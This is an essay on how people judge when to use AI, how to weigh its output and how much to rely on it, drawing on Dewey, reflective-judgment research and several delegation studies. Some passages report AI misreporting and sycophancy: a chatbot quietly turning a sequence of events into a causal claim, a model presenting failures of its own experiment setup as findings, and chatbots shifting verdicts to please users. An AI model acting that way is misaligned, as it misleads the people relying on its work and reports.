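# Judging when and how to use AI in inquiry, and how far to rely on it

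## What reflective judgment about AI use involves

Reflective judgment means weighing evidence and alternatives to reach and revise a conclusion about a question that has no certain answer. People who use AI to study, write, do research or advise others need it both before they open a chatbot and after it answers. The idea goes back to the American philosopher John Dewey, and two researchers on adult development built a stage model on it around 1980.

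A planning student drafts a memo for a county on whether a proposed limit on urban growth would protect farmland without reducing employment. The draft includes the fact that farmland loss slowed in two neighboring counties after they adopted such limits, but also that a recession began there in the same year. The student pastes the memo into a chatbot and asks for an improved version. The chatbot puts the paragraphs in a better order and shortens the sentences. It also rewrites the passage on the neighboring counties to say that growth limits slowed farmland loss there, and removes the mention of the recession. It adds a paragraph with a warning that growth limits can raise house prices and drive employers away, and a citation to a study the student has never opened. A supervisor compares the two versions and asks what improved.

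The student can easily account for the new order and the shorter sentences. They are rhetorical polish, which improves wording, structure or tone without changing the claims, evidence or reasoning. The change to the passage about the neighbors made the analysis worse, although it improved the prose and looks like polish too. It turned a report of two events in sequence into a causal claim and dropped the one fact that counted against that claim. The student can't say much about the new paragraph yet. It may be the best part of the memo, or the study it cites may not exist, and the student can't find out which by rereading it.

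### Inquiry and its levels

In *How We Think*, Dewey (1910) distinguished beliefs that people pick up through tradition, instruction or imitation from beliefs whose grounds they have examined. He defined reflective thought as the "active, persistent, and careful consideration of any belief" in light of what supports it and what follows from it. Whether a belief is reflective depends on how someone reached it, not on whether it is true. Dewey's example is historically inaccurate but still illustrates the point: Columbus reached his belief about the shape of the earth by inquiry, so it would have been a different sort of belief from his contemporaries' even if it had turned out to be wrong.

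Inquiry starts with a difficulty. Dewey's example is a traveler at a fork in an unfamiliar road, who can either trust to luck or look for evidence that favors one branch. Past experience suggests an answer, and the quality of the thinking depends on what the person does with it. The easiest course is to accept the first plausible suggestion, because that ends the discomfort of not knowing. Reflection means "judgment suspended during further inquiry", and Dewey admitted that the suspense is somewhat painful. A chatbot can end it in seconds. The planning student's draft contained a real open question, since either the growth limits or the recession might have slowed the loss of farmland, but the revision removed it.

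*Reflective Judgment* (King and Kitchener, 2004) reviews 25 years of research into how late adolescents and adults reason about ill-structured problems, which nobody can define completely or solve with certainty, such as whether a growth policy will protect farmland without sacrificing jobs. In an hour-long interview, a trained interviewer presents several of these problems (the accuracy of the news, the safety of food additives, the building of the pyramids) and asks the person how sure they are, whether one view is better than another, and how experts can disagree. Raters then score the assumptions about knowledge that the answers reveal, using a model with seven stages grouped into three levels. King and Kitchener wrote long before anyone could put the farmland question to a language model, but it is fairly easy to work out how a person at each level would take the reply.

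In pre-reflective thinking (Stages 1 to 3), people assume that every question has a correct answer and that some authority has it or eventually will. The University of Michigan's *The Reflective Judgment Stages* gives a typical Stage 2 remark: "If it is on the news, it has to be true." Someone reasoning this way asks a chatbot whether growth limits protect farmland and copies down the reply. If their authority is a teacher who has said that chatbots make things up, they may instead refuse to use one, but in both cases they have looked at no evidence about farmland.

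Quasi-reflective thinkers (Stages 4 and 5) accept that knowledge is uncertain and that evidence matters, but they connect their conclusions only loosely to the evidence. One Stage 4 respondent would not call either of two views better because "there is no way of proving either one". A student at this level might ask an AI the farmland question twice in different words, get two different answers, decide that it is a matter of opinion, and keep the one that suits the memo.

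Reflective thinkers (Stages 6 and 7) also expect uncertainty, but they hold that some conclusions are more reasonable than others given the evidence so far. A Stage 7 respondent, asked how to know what to believe, described reading widely and estimating "where the weight of the evidence lies". A reflective thinker would treat the chatbot's answer as one piece of evidence among several. They might look for a county that had the recession without the growth limit, write that the limit probably explains part of the slowdown, and be willing to revise that conclusion if better figures turned up.

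Few students reason like this consistently. Across 25 American studies that used the interview, mean scores rose from 3.6 in the first year of college to 4.0 in the last, and reached 5.3 among advanced doctoral students, the only group that used reflective assumptions consistently. These are probably low estimates, since the interview includes no examples or practice. King and Kitchener found that most people draw on two adjacent stages at once, and they do not claim that the sequence holds in every culture.

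In *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, Lau, Low and colleagues (2026) apply reflective judgment to AI and broaden it to include the social harms of relying on AI, such as bias and environmental damage. They pair it with verification, such as looking up a cited reference, and with a willingness to learn how the systems work. Pairing it with verification makes sense because a person can have sound views about uncertainty and still not open the cited study.

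### Judging whether the work is good

The supervisor's question concerns the memo more than the farmland, and it calls on another ability. Evaluative judgment is the ability to judge the quality of work, one's own or another's, against a standard one can state. Bearman, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Developing evaluative judgement for a time of generative artificial intelligence*, break it into two parts: a person needs some idea of what good work looks like, and has to apply it to a particular piece. The standard depends on the piece. Programmers ask whether code meets its requirements efficiently; philosophers ask whether an essay argues something original and answers its opponents. Beginners tend to take criteria one at a time, as in a grading rubric, while experts often see the quality of a thing whole and could not list everything that went into the verdict. That sits a little awkwardly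 with the demand for a standard one can state. The way out is to ask whether the person can defend the verdict by the accepted standards of the field, however they arrived at it. (Which criteria students in fact use is an empirical question.)

People need this ability more now that AI lets almost anyone produce work with what Bearman and colleagues call "the superficial appearance of quality". They propose three areas for teaching to focus on.

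Students should learn to judge AI outputs, which can have problems other than invented facts. An accurate paragraph can still be too generic to be useful, or rest on outdated assumptions. Bearman and colleagues suggest that students chart where an output disagrees with sources they know to be credible, and compare several AI versions with their own version.

Reflective judgment also covers the student's process of using the tool, including whether the prompts were good, whether the course allows this use, and whether pasting the memo into a chatbot gave away data that the county wanted kept private. A student may have good reasons to stop even when the output is excellent. Bearman and colleagues also do not want anyone to happen on a right answer by a faulty method.

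The remaining proposal has AI assess the student's own judgments. The planning student grades the memo against the course rubric, asks the chatbot to grade it too, and looks at where the two grades differ. This can help even if the chatbot isn't an expert, because arguing against a dubious verdict is itself practice and offends nobody. But a chatbot may also change its verdict to agree with the user, and judging whether its appraisal has merit requires the ability the exercise is meant to build. Bearman and colleagues recognize this problem and want students to get feedback from teachers and peers as well. Their conceptual paper makes a reasonable case for the three foci but does not test whether students who follow them judge any better.

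### Understanding, and taking a source's word for it

Suppose the cited study exists and supports the new paragraph. The student now has a true, well-sourced belief that growth limits can raise house prices, but may not understand it. Understanding something means grasping it well enough to explain it, apply it to a new case and spot errors without help.

Many philosophers also define understanding by what a person can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes the view of Catherine Elgin and others that people who understand something can draw new inferences and handle new cases, as a mechanic can make sense of an unfamiliar engine. Alison Hills calls this cognitive control. Other philosophers doubt that these abilities are anything special, since ordinary knowledge takes abilities too, but new cases are still a practical test of understanding. The student's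 test might be to predict what a growth limit would do to prices in a county with plenty of empty building land inside the line. A student who sees that the limit works by restricting the supply of land will expect a smaller effect, while one who has only the chatbot's sentence will be stuck. Dewey used much the same test, and thought the surest sign of an empty generalization was its failure to extend to new cases.

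Philosophers disagree about whether a source can pass on understanding. *Testifying Understanding* (Boyd, 2017) discusses Duncan Pritchard's case of a parent who tells a young son that their house burned down because of faulty wiring. The boy may now know the cause, but he does not understand why the house burned, because he has no conception of how wiring could start a fire. Linda Zagzebski holds that nobody can give another person understanding directly, and that a good teacher can at best recreate the conditions in which a student acquires it. Boyd argues that being told is enough when something is easy to understand, or easy for a particular person with the right background. When a latecomer says "traffic", for example, the person who has been waiting understands. Boyd's view seems to fit AI explanations better. The same paragraph on house prices can give an economist understanding and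 the planning student only a true sentence, and nothing in the paragraph shows which has happened.

Dewey treated what other people tell us as testimony, which we should use as evidence in forming our own judgment, and he warned against presenting it to pupils as something to accept ready-made. AI output is an unusual kind of testimony because, as Lau and colleagues point out, users cannot inspect the premises and steps behind it as they can with an explicit human argument. Users therefore have reason to give more weight to a study the AI cites than to how smoothly the AI's paragraph reads.

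### Trust, reliance and offloading

Trust is an attitude toward a system, while reliance is the act of going by its output. People often have one without the other. An analyst who distrusts chatbots may still send off an AI-written memo because the deadline is an hour away, and a colleague who admires them may rewrite every line they produce. The system's errors reach other people when a user relies on its output, whether or not the user trusts it.

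Overreliance is accepting an AI output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting one that is right and better than one's own answer. Lau and colleagues use "overreliance" more loosely, for a tendency to depend on AI more than its accuracy warrants. Calibrated reliance avoids both errors by relying on AI only when it is more likely to be right than oneself, a rule that researchers have since expressed in formulas. Users can misjudge their own accuracy as easily as the AI's. Judging their own accuracy takes metacognition, which is monitoring and steering one's own thinking, including knowing what one does not know. King and Kitchener distinguish metacognition from the assumptions about knowledge that they measure. For example, a student can correctly believe that planning questions are uncertain without realizing how little they know about house prices.

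Delegation means handing all or part of a task to an AI system. It usually brings cognitive offloading, the use of an outside aid to reduce the mental work that a task demands, which people also do with shopping lists and calculators. Offloading is fine in itself, and Lau and colleagues note that people can use search engines and AI tools to reduce the effort of checking. But it matters which work a person offloads. The student loses little if the chatbot fixes the commas, but if it settles whether the recession matters, the student has offloaded the question the memo was meant to answer.

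### The judgments a user faces

Parsons (2026) argues in *Judging How to Think with AI as a Tool for Thought*, a short workshop paper, that trust and reliance leave out much of what happens between opening the chatbot and signing the memo. The paper treats judgment as managing commitments. A commitment is anything the rest of the work has to respect, such as a claim, an assumption or a criterion, and the user has to decide which ones to accept, reject, verify, put off, revise or endorse. Parsons names eight recurring judgments, and the right-hand column applies them to the farmland memo.

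| Judgment | What the user decides | In the farmland memo |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating | Whether to bring AI in at this step | Write the first draft alone, then open the chatbot |
| Bounding | What the AI may propose within its task | Ask for objections, and rule out changes to factual claims |
| Stabilizing | Which suggestions become fixed points for later reasoning | Adopt a ten-year horizon, marked as provisional |
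| Scrutinizing | What to check before taking it over, and how | Open the cited study; let the commas go |
| Integrating | How to reshape AI material to fit the rest | Rewrite the house-price paragraph for this county's land supply |
| Limiting | What to keep away from the AI altogether | Decide without it how many lost jobs the farmland is worth |
| Revising | What else must change when a commitment changes | Put the recession back, then soften the recommendation that leaned on the causal claim |
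| Owning | Which claims to endorse and answer for | Sign only what one could defend before the county board |

The questions are in roughly the order they come up, but Parsons does not mean them as fixed stages, and a user may go back to any of them. Bounding sets terms for work the AI will do, while limiting marks off work it should not do at all. A claim can also be stable without being owned. For example, the student may reason from the ten-year horizon for a week and never be willing to defend it in public.

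Stabilizing is perhaps the easiest to miss. The student never decided to adopt the causal claim about the neighboring counties, but it came in with the shorter sentences and became a settled part of the memo. Bounding also goes wrong in a way that is easy to miss when a user types a vague request and then adjusts the goal to fit the output.

Parsons compares two people drafting an analytical county memo. The first asks AI for a finished draft and accepts it with hardly a check. The second starts with an outline, asks the AI only for counterpoints, checks a cited claim, revises, and takes responsibility for the result. The two memos may look equally good. If they are, how they were written doesn't matter for something like a routine email, and Parsons allows for deliberately skipping checks when little is at stake. It matters more for the county memo, because when new figures arrive or the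 supervisor asks about the recession, the second writer knows which parts depend on which, while the first has to start again. Parsons also suggests that experts actively manage their commitments, while novices let the output substitute for that work. This is plausible, but the paper is an analysis and has no data on it.

The planning student overseeing AI for a single document does the same job as a regulator, or an engineer monitoring a deployed system. The student decides what the system may do, checks what it did, can reject it, and answers for the outcome. Nobody further up is likely to catch the missing recession, since the county board will see only the finished memo. Parsons holds the user responsible even where AI has shaped much of the reasoning, so if the cited study does not exist, the error is the student's.

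## Deciding whether to use AI for a task

The planning student could have written the farmland memo without a chatbot. People often decide in a second or two whether to use AI. A more careful person would compare what they can expect from the task with and without it. This comparison shows how two people with the same task and the same chatbot can be right to choose differently. It is simple in principle, but the numbers it needs are hard to find.

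### The calculation

The expected value of an option is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up. Suppose, to keep things short, that a piece of work turns out either good or bad. The choice then depends on these quantities:

- $p_0$ and $p_1$: the chance of a good result without AI, and with AI after checking
- $V$: how much more a good result is worth than a bad one
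- $t_0$ and $t_1$: the hours the work takes without AI and with it, leaving out the checking
- $w$: what an hour is worth, given what else the person could do with it
- $C$: the cost of checking
- $L$: the value of what the person would have learned by doing the work

The gain from delegating is

$$G = (p_1 - p_0)V + w(t_0 - t_1) - C - L$$

and delegation makes sense when $G$ is above zero. $C$ is a given number here, though in practice people also have to decide how much checking is worth doing.

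Say a county needs a two-page brief on what eight studies found about growth limits and house prices. A staff planner who has written dozens of these briefs must deliver it tomorrow, along with two other documents. A planning student is writing the same brief for a course exercise. The figures below are invented but plausible.

| | Planner | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good brief without AI | 90% | 60% |
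| Chance of a good brief with AI, after checking | 85% | 80% |
| Value of a good brief over a bad one | $2,000 | $200 |
| Change in expected quality | −$100 | +$40 |
| Writing time saved | 5 hours at $100: +$500 | 9 hours at $15: +$135 |
| Checking | 1 hour: −$100 | 3 hours: −$45 |
| Learning lost | −$20 | −$400 |
| Gain from delegating | +$280 | −$270 |

The planner should delegate and the student shouldn't, even though AI makes the student's brief better and the planner's slightly worse. The planner accepts a small loss of quality because the deadline makes an hour very valuable. In a quiet week, with an hour worth only $30, the planner would gain nothing by delegating. Leaving aside the value of learning, the student would come out $130 ahead by delegating, so doing so is a mistake only if the exercise teaches something worth more than $130. Practice in reading and comparing studies probably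 is worth more than that if the student is going to write such briefs for a living.

The rule for calibrated reliance compares only the chances of being right, so it covers just the first term of the formula. That is enough when someone already has both answers and must pick one, but time and learning also count when they are deciding whether to do the work at all.

Either person can use AI for only part of the brief. The formula applies to each part of a task separately, so AI may be worth using for some parts and not others. The student might read the studies and write the summary alone, then ask a chatbot for objections and let it fix the commas. The student would still do most of the learning and get some of the improvement in quality.

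The calculation is also useful when the inputs are rough, because it shows how wrong an estimate would have to be to change the decision. The planner estimates an 85% chance of a good brief with AI, but delegating is worthwhile as long as the chance is above 71%, which is 19 points below the planner's chance of writing a good one alone. The estimate can therefore be almost 14 points too high without changing the decision, though people can be wrong by more than that.

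### Whether the AI can do it

It is hard to judge the chance of a good result with AI because the tasks that are hard for AI are not the same as those that are hard for people. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* and gave the problem its usual name, the "jagged technological frontier". The paper reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of the firm's consultants below management level. The journal version is recent, but the consultants used GPT-4 as it stood in April 2023.

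Every consultant first did a task without AI as a baseline. The experimenters then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to prompt it. About half of them spent the main session on 18 tasks for developing a new shoe for a neglected market, such as listing ideas, segmenting customers and drafting a press release. Graders scored the answers from 1 to 10, and the average was 4.4 without AI, 5.7 with GPT-4 and 5.9 with GPT-4 and the training. The consultants with AI also finished about 12% more of the tasks and worked about 25% faster. Consultants in both the top and bottom halves at baseline improved, and the bottom half gained more.

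The other half of the consultants were given a business case in which they had to identify the company brand with the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet of figures and some interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed what the figures meant, and GPT-4 tended to miss this when someone simply pasted everything in. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those using GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had training in prompting. (According to the paper's abstract, AI users were "19% less likely" to be correct, but the difference is 19 percentage points.) The training seems, if anything, to have reduced accuracy, although the difference between the two AI groups is only weakly significant.

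Consultants who used GPT-4 without training saved just under seven minutes on the case, but their accuracy fell by 14 percentage points. By the formula, even if they lost no learning, using GPT-4 was worthwhile only if a correct recommendation is worth less than about 50 minutes of a consultant's time. Those who also received training saved 11 minutes and lost 24 points. Almost no company choosing a brand to invest in would want to lose that much accuracy to save so little time.

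The consultants were free to ignore GPT-4, the work was close to their daily jobs, and their bonuses were partly at stake. They still didn't see that this task was different. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest several reasons. Language models have abilities that nobody designed into them, so a list of intended uses helps little. Their wrong answers are plausible. Developers offered no guidance on which tasks suited the models, so people had to learn by trial and error or from online forums. Success on similar tasks also encourages people to stop paying attention. In the brand case, graders who did not know the right answer rated the recommendations written with AI as more coherent and persuasive than the others, even when the AI-assisted recommendations were wrong, and a consultant rereading the draft would have had the same impression.

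The experiment has only one task outside the frontier, and the designers chose it because GPT-4 struggled with it, so we can't infer how common such tasks are. The team and senior consultants had to run pretests and revise several times before they were confident which side of the frontier each task was on. If they couldn't tell just by looking at a task, a user with ten minutes to spare probably can't either.

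A 2023 model's mistakes are a poor guide to what models get wrong now. One of the better sources on current models is a series of tests by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and has tried to automate its own work. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the work by the standards it applies to its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average.

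That doesn't mean $p_1$ is 65%, because the score is the share of requirements that an output met. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these outputs if an employee had submitted it. The models may also have earned their points on the easier requirements. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as a key finding about what those models could do. A reader who hadn't looked at the setup would have had no reason to doubt it.

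The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment or picking up a style from examples. One task was dropped from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. But when the same model designed a more ambitious graphic, with many examples of Epoch's style to work from, it put too much information in it. Someone who had seen only the basic charts would reasonably have expected the graphic to be fine.

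In November Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, again graded by people. Two Claude models reached contractor level at analyzing a data center. On research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason not to rely on a chatbot's answer about whether to delegate a task to it.

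The 17-point gap between the two leading models matters to anyone who chooses tools by their benchmark scores, because the two are roughly level on Epoch's own index of benchmark results. The tasks are all from one research group, and its standard is whether AI could replace an employee. A user who plans to correct the output can apply a lower standard, since work that fails as a finished product may still be a good draft if finding and fixing its mistakes (which counts toward $C$) takes less time than the draft saved.

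The frontier has moved a long way since 2023, but it isn't obviously easier to see. Ethan Mollick, who helped design the consultant experiment, tried Fable 5.2 before its release. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he judges it almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and says its remaining weak spots are hard to describe because they are now seldom plain mistakes or made-up facts. A user can look up a citation to see if it was invented, but it is much harder to notice that an analysis uses the model's first idea, with no search for a better one.

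### How people carry trust from one task to the next

When people don't reliably know which tasks AI can do well, they rely on experience. Much of that experience comes from other tasks, because the same chatbot corrects grammar, plans trips and explains statistics. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested how people use that experience.

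In one study, 240 American adults recruited online worked with what appeared to be a single AI assistant on three kinds of task: spotting grammatical errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The assistant's answers were scripted to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures, and the order of the tasks varied from person to person. In each of ten rounds per task, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

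People carried their impression of the AI over from one task to the next. For every 10 points more accurate they thought it was at the end of one task, they expected it to be about 3 points more accurate at the start of the next (about 4 in a simpler statistical model). Once the researchers accounted for this impression, the AI's actual accuracy on the earlier task made no further difference to what people expected.

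Biswas and colleagues treat any carryover as irrational because the tasks were unrelated, which seems too strict. A person who knows nothing about an assistant's travel planning has some reason to treat its grammar as weak evidence of its general ability. In this experiment, though, that kind of evidence was misleading. Someone who went from pictures to grammar expected a lot from the AI on grammar, where it was wrong seven times in ten. The jagged frontier creates the same problem, since an AI's success at one task is a poor guide to how well it will do the next.

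A bad first guess would matter less if people corrected it quickly. To see how fast they should have, the researchers compared them with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. After the $t$-th answer, the estimate should move by

$$\Delta b_t = \frac{f_t - m_{t-1}}{n_0 + t}$$

where $f_t$ is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and $m_{t-1}$ is the estimate that the rule gives before that answer. The number $n_0$ is how many past answers the person's starting belief is worth, so a large $n_0$ means a stubborn belief. The researchers worked it out for each person by asking, before the task began, what they would think after one correct answer and after one wrong one.

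A person might start out thinking the AI is right 70% of the time, and hold that belief as firmly as if they had seen four answers. If the first answer is wrong, their estimate should change by $(0 - 0.70)/(4 + 1)$, a drop of 14 points to 56%. On average, participants changed their estimates about half as much as this formula gives, which would leave this person at 63%. Their estimates moved in the right direction, but by less than they had said one answer would move them.

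They also had unusually good conditions for learning, because they saw the correct answer every time, whereas the planner with the brief may never find out that the AI misread one of the eight studies. However, the assistant was simulated and its accuracy was fixed, and people might pay more attention to errors that have consequences for them at work.

People's beliefs about the AI strongly affected whether they let it answer. Confidence in themselves made them less likely to do so, as it should, but this effect was somewhat smaller. People who scored higher on an AI literacy questionnaire expected the AI to be more accurate before they had seen it do anything, so knowing about AI did not make them more cautious, at least at the start.

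### Knowing one's own ability

The formula also depends on $p_0$, the chance of doing well alone, which people often misjudge too. Suppose three people all know that an AI is right 75% of the time on some kind of question. The first is right 60% of the time alone and knows it, so they take the AI's answers and gain 15 percentage points. The second is also right 60% of the time but believes it is 85%, so they keep their own answers and gain nothing. The third is right 85% of the time but believes it is about 70%, so they defer to the AI and lose 10 points.

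*The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern in an experiment with 732 participants. AI improved the performance of less able people most, as it did with the consultants' shoe task. But among people of equal ability, those who judged their own ability accurately gained more. People who had low ability and knew it gained the most. The researchers calculated that AI would narrow the gap between strong and weak performers nearly twice as much as it already does if everyone judged their own ability accurately.

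Telling people how accurate an AI is, as is commonly advised, won't help them much unless they also know how accurate they are themselves. Besides teaching the planning student about housing, the first few unaided briefs give the student the only way to estimate the 60%.

### What delegation costs in understanding

The last term in the formula, $L$, matters for professionals as well as students. The planner's $20 is reasonable for someone who has written dozens of briefs and has little left to learn from one more. But professionals also use AI for work they haven't done before, and then the loss may be much larger.

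In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 employees of a large technology company do an assignment the company had used to hire data scientists. Five were data scientists, and the others were designers, product managers and software engineers. All 20 had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, using an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step work by itself), and they talked through their thinking as they worked.

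The instructions said that the data did not record who had left, so participants had to construct a stand-in. The agent's default way of doing this was circular. It might, for example, label people as leavers because they worked long hours and attended few meetings, and then "predict" leaving from hours and meetings. Such a model reports accuracy above 90% but reveals nothing about who actually leaves. Of the 15 participants who produced a trained model, 11 submitted one with this flaw, and none of the 11 had noticed it. Four of them were people the researchers counted as experts because of their experience with data.

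The more participants left to the agent, the more of the assignment they completed and the less they understood of the result. The correlation between staying in control and understanding was 0.73, which is high for a study of people at work. Two designers handed in complete notebooks but could not answer any of the questions about what their models did. An expert data scientist understood everything but finished only an eighth of the task.

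Experts scored 51% on understanding and novices scored 22%, but three of the eight experts scored zero. One of the three had given the work to several agents at once, examined none of their intermediate steps, and run out of time before reviewing their results.

The study is small and drawn entirely from one company. The half-hour limit also exaggerates the trade-off, because job applicants had several days for the same assignment. According to the paper's abstract, people who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid work, but the difference in validity between participants with high and low understanding was not statistically significant. Ma and colleagues present the study as a source of hypotheses. The finding about understanding is the most solid, and it isn't very surprising.

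For the decision to delegate, it means that $L$ and $C$ are both high for the same people. AI gives the biggest boost to those who couldn't have done the task alone, and they are also the least able to check the result or explain it to anyone. One participant, a designer who distrusted AI, said that they felt uncomfortable asking it to do something they didn't know how to do, "But I need to." Understanding can also have a value beyond the education of the person who has it. Another designer would not have let the AI do everything if they had to present the result to the company's leadership and answer for it. The planner is in the same position if a board member asks about the third study. (Whether heavy use of AI also weakens skills that people already have is a longer-term question.)

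People may not know how much they delegate to AI. Before the session, participants said how involved they usually stayed when working with AI, and the researchers later rated how involved they had been during the session. Seven of the 12 novices had claimed more involvement than they showed, and none had claimed less. Experts were about right on average. Some of the gap may have arisen because the question was about their usual work and the session's task was unfamiliar. Still, a novice who plans to "use AI but stay in charge" should probably expect to hand over more than planned.

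### Whether it saved any time

Saving time is the most common reason to delegate, but people can misjudge whether AI saves them time. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a randomized trial by Becker and colleagues. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The programmers predicted that AI would reduce their time by 24%. Afterward they believed it had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower, as Ma and colleagues also note.

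The slowdown itself is out of date. METR began a follow-up with newer tools, and its estimates in an early 2026 update leaned toward a speedup. But METR considered them unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and left out tasks they didn't want to do unaided. AI may well have helped most with those tasks, so it probably makes such programmers faster now, and by more than the follow-up could measure. But the original trial also showed that experienced people can finish a task and be wrong about whether a tool helped them or slowed them down, and a better tool won't necessarily correct that mistake. Waiting for an answer and reading it may feel like less work than writing, even when it takes longer.

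Timing tasks is a more reliable way to find out whether AI saves time than going by impression. Someone who does the same sort of task every week could toss a coin each time to decide whether to use AI, and record the total time, including prompting and corrections. A dozen tasks won't settle a difference of 5%, but they would probably reveal an error as large as the programmers'. Few people will do this, especially once they have come to dislike working without AI.

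### Going to AI first

For many users, choosing AI has become a habit. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 119 software practitioners in 17 countries. About half said they often or very often put AI ahead of other resources, such as documentation or discussions with peers. A clear majority said they frequently ignored coworkers or meetings and trusted AI to complete their tasks. The researchers recruited mainly through an online platform and sought a range of experiences, so these figures don't show how common the habits are among software practitioners in general.

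Senior people were noticeably less likely than junior and mid-level people to put AI ahead of documentation and colleagues. Perhaps they know better what a colleague can offer, or formed their habits earlier. We can't tell from the survey which explanation is right.

de Souza Santos and colleagues count turning to AI first as a form of overreliance. By the definition used here it isn't, because overreliance means accepting an output that is wrong, and most of these programmers said they would not put AI-written code into a live product without human review. They were careful about the answer and much less careful about whom to ask. These are separate decisions, and care over one doesn't make up for haste over the other.

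Their answers also point to an option missing from the planner's table, which compares delegating only with doing the work alone. People can often ask a colleague, who may know why the code is written in a strange way, or that the county board rejected the same argument last year. An AI has no access to that knowledge unless someone wrote it down. A fair comparison sets AI against the best alternative, so $p_0$ should be the chance of success with a colleague's help if help is available. Asking a colleague takes two people's time, which is a real drawback and no doubt part of why people ask less.

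Going to AI first out of habit is reasonable for small tasks such as writing a regular expression, where deciding whether to use AI would take longer than the task itself. The habit is less reasonable when people stop seeing that they have a choice. When asked how they would manage without AI, 35 of the 119 respondents said it would make little or no difference, including one who would go back to Google and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Another 45 expected to be slower or to need more effort. But 19 described AI as their preferred or default source of support, and one of them said they would wait until it was available again.

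## The criteria people use to judge AI output

After an AI system answers, the user has to decide whether the answer is good enough to use. Epoch AI could grade its models' work because it already had standards for its employees. Someone using a chatbot alone usually has no written standard and judges the answer by whatever seems to matter at the time. Students, the group researchers have studied most closely, use a wide range of criteria, many of which have little to do with whether the answer is true.

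### Eight things students look for

Lee and Yu (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Use AI Critically?*, collected students' criteria while the students worked on a course project with a chatbot the researchers had built. The 44 participants came from two universities in the southern United States. Thirty-two were taking a master's course in instructional technology, which includes designing training and lessons, and 12 were undergraduates training to be teachers. The chatbot gave its suggestions in short segments and usually ended with a question for the student. The student then had to choose "Accept" or "Adapt" and write down why, including the criteria they had considered.

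The students sent 229 messages in all. Half of them sent three or fewer, and the most active sent 22. They asked the chatbot to explain concepts and used it to plan, brainstorm, draft, revise and get feedback. Lee and Yu sorted the students' reasons into eight "lenses" in four groups.

| Group | Lens | What the student wants to know | A student's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | Accuracy | Is it correct? | "It explained the concept well." |
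| Epistemic | Completeness | Is there enough detail? | "Need more examples." |
| Contextual | Task alignment | Does it fit the assignment? | "This isn't aligned with my assignment objective." |
| Contextual | Personalization | Does it suit the people it is for? | "I need it to match my audience." |
| Practical | Practicality | Would it work? | "Not realistic." |
| Practical | Creativity | Is it different from the usual ideas? | "Too generic." |
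| Ethical | Bias and fairness | Does it put any group at a disadvantage? | "Is it neutral or biased?" |
| Ethical | Ethics and responsibility | Would it be right to act on it? | "whether it would cross an ethical line" |

Accuracy is only one of the eight lenses, although advice on using AI critically often goes no further than "check the facts". An accurate answer can still be useless. If the chatbot had filled the planning student's memo with correct national figures on house prices, the county would have learned nothing about its own farmland. Lee and Yu want students to choose lenses based on the task and what could go wrong, rather than apply all eight to every reply.

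The list probably depends a lot on who the students were. People who design lessons learn to think about their audience and whether an activity would work in a classroom, while programmers might start with whether the code runs. Lee and Yu also don't count how many students used each lens, so we can't tell whether many of them thought of fairness or only a few. The chatbot asked for criteria, so the list shows what students can name when asked, and they may think of fewer criteria when nobody asks.

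A user can apply some of these criteria just by reading the reply. It is easy to see that an answer is generic, or that it has only one example. Accuracy is different, because the user has to compare the reply with something else. Completeness can be deceptive in the same way. The planning student could have seen at once that the revised memo was short of examples, but only someone who knew about the recession could have seen that it was missing. (Students also find it easier to judge how a text is organized than to judge its ideas.)

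Some of the comments on accuracy are weaker evidence than they seem. A student who needed a concept explained would have struggled to tell whether the explanation was correct, so "It explained the concept well" may only mean that it was clear. Another student was looking for accuracy but was "really open to all suggestions" and meant to check the facts afterward, though the study doesn't show whether that student did.

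### Accepting a suggestion or changing it

Lee and Yu could test whether editing an answer is a sign of critical use and accepting it unchanged a sign of laziness, because every student had chosen a button to either accept or adapt the chatbot's suggestions. Going by the standard errors they report, 16 students accepted the suggestions and 28 adapted them.

The students who accepted were more satisfied with the chatbot than those who adapted, averaging 4.63 against 4.14 (p = 0.036). This is unsurprising, since people tend to change what they don't like. Lee and Yu also scored the students on information evaluation, using an existing scale of how critically people examine the relevance, credibility and logic of AI responses. The students who accepted averaged 1.44 and those who adapted averaged 1.61, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.65).

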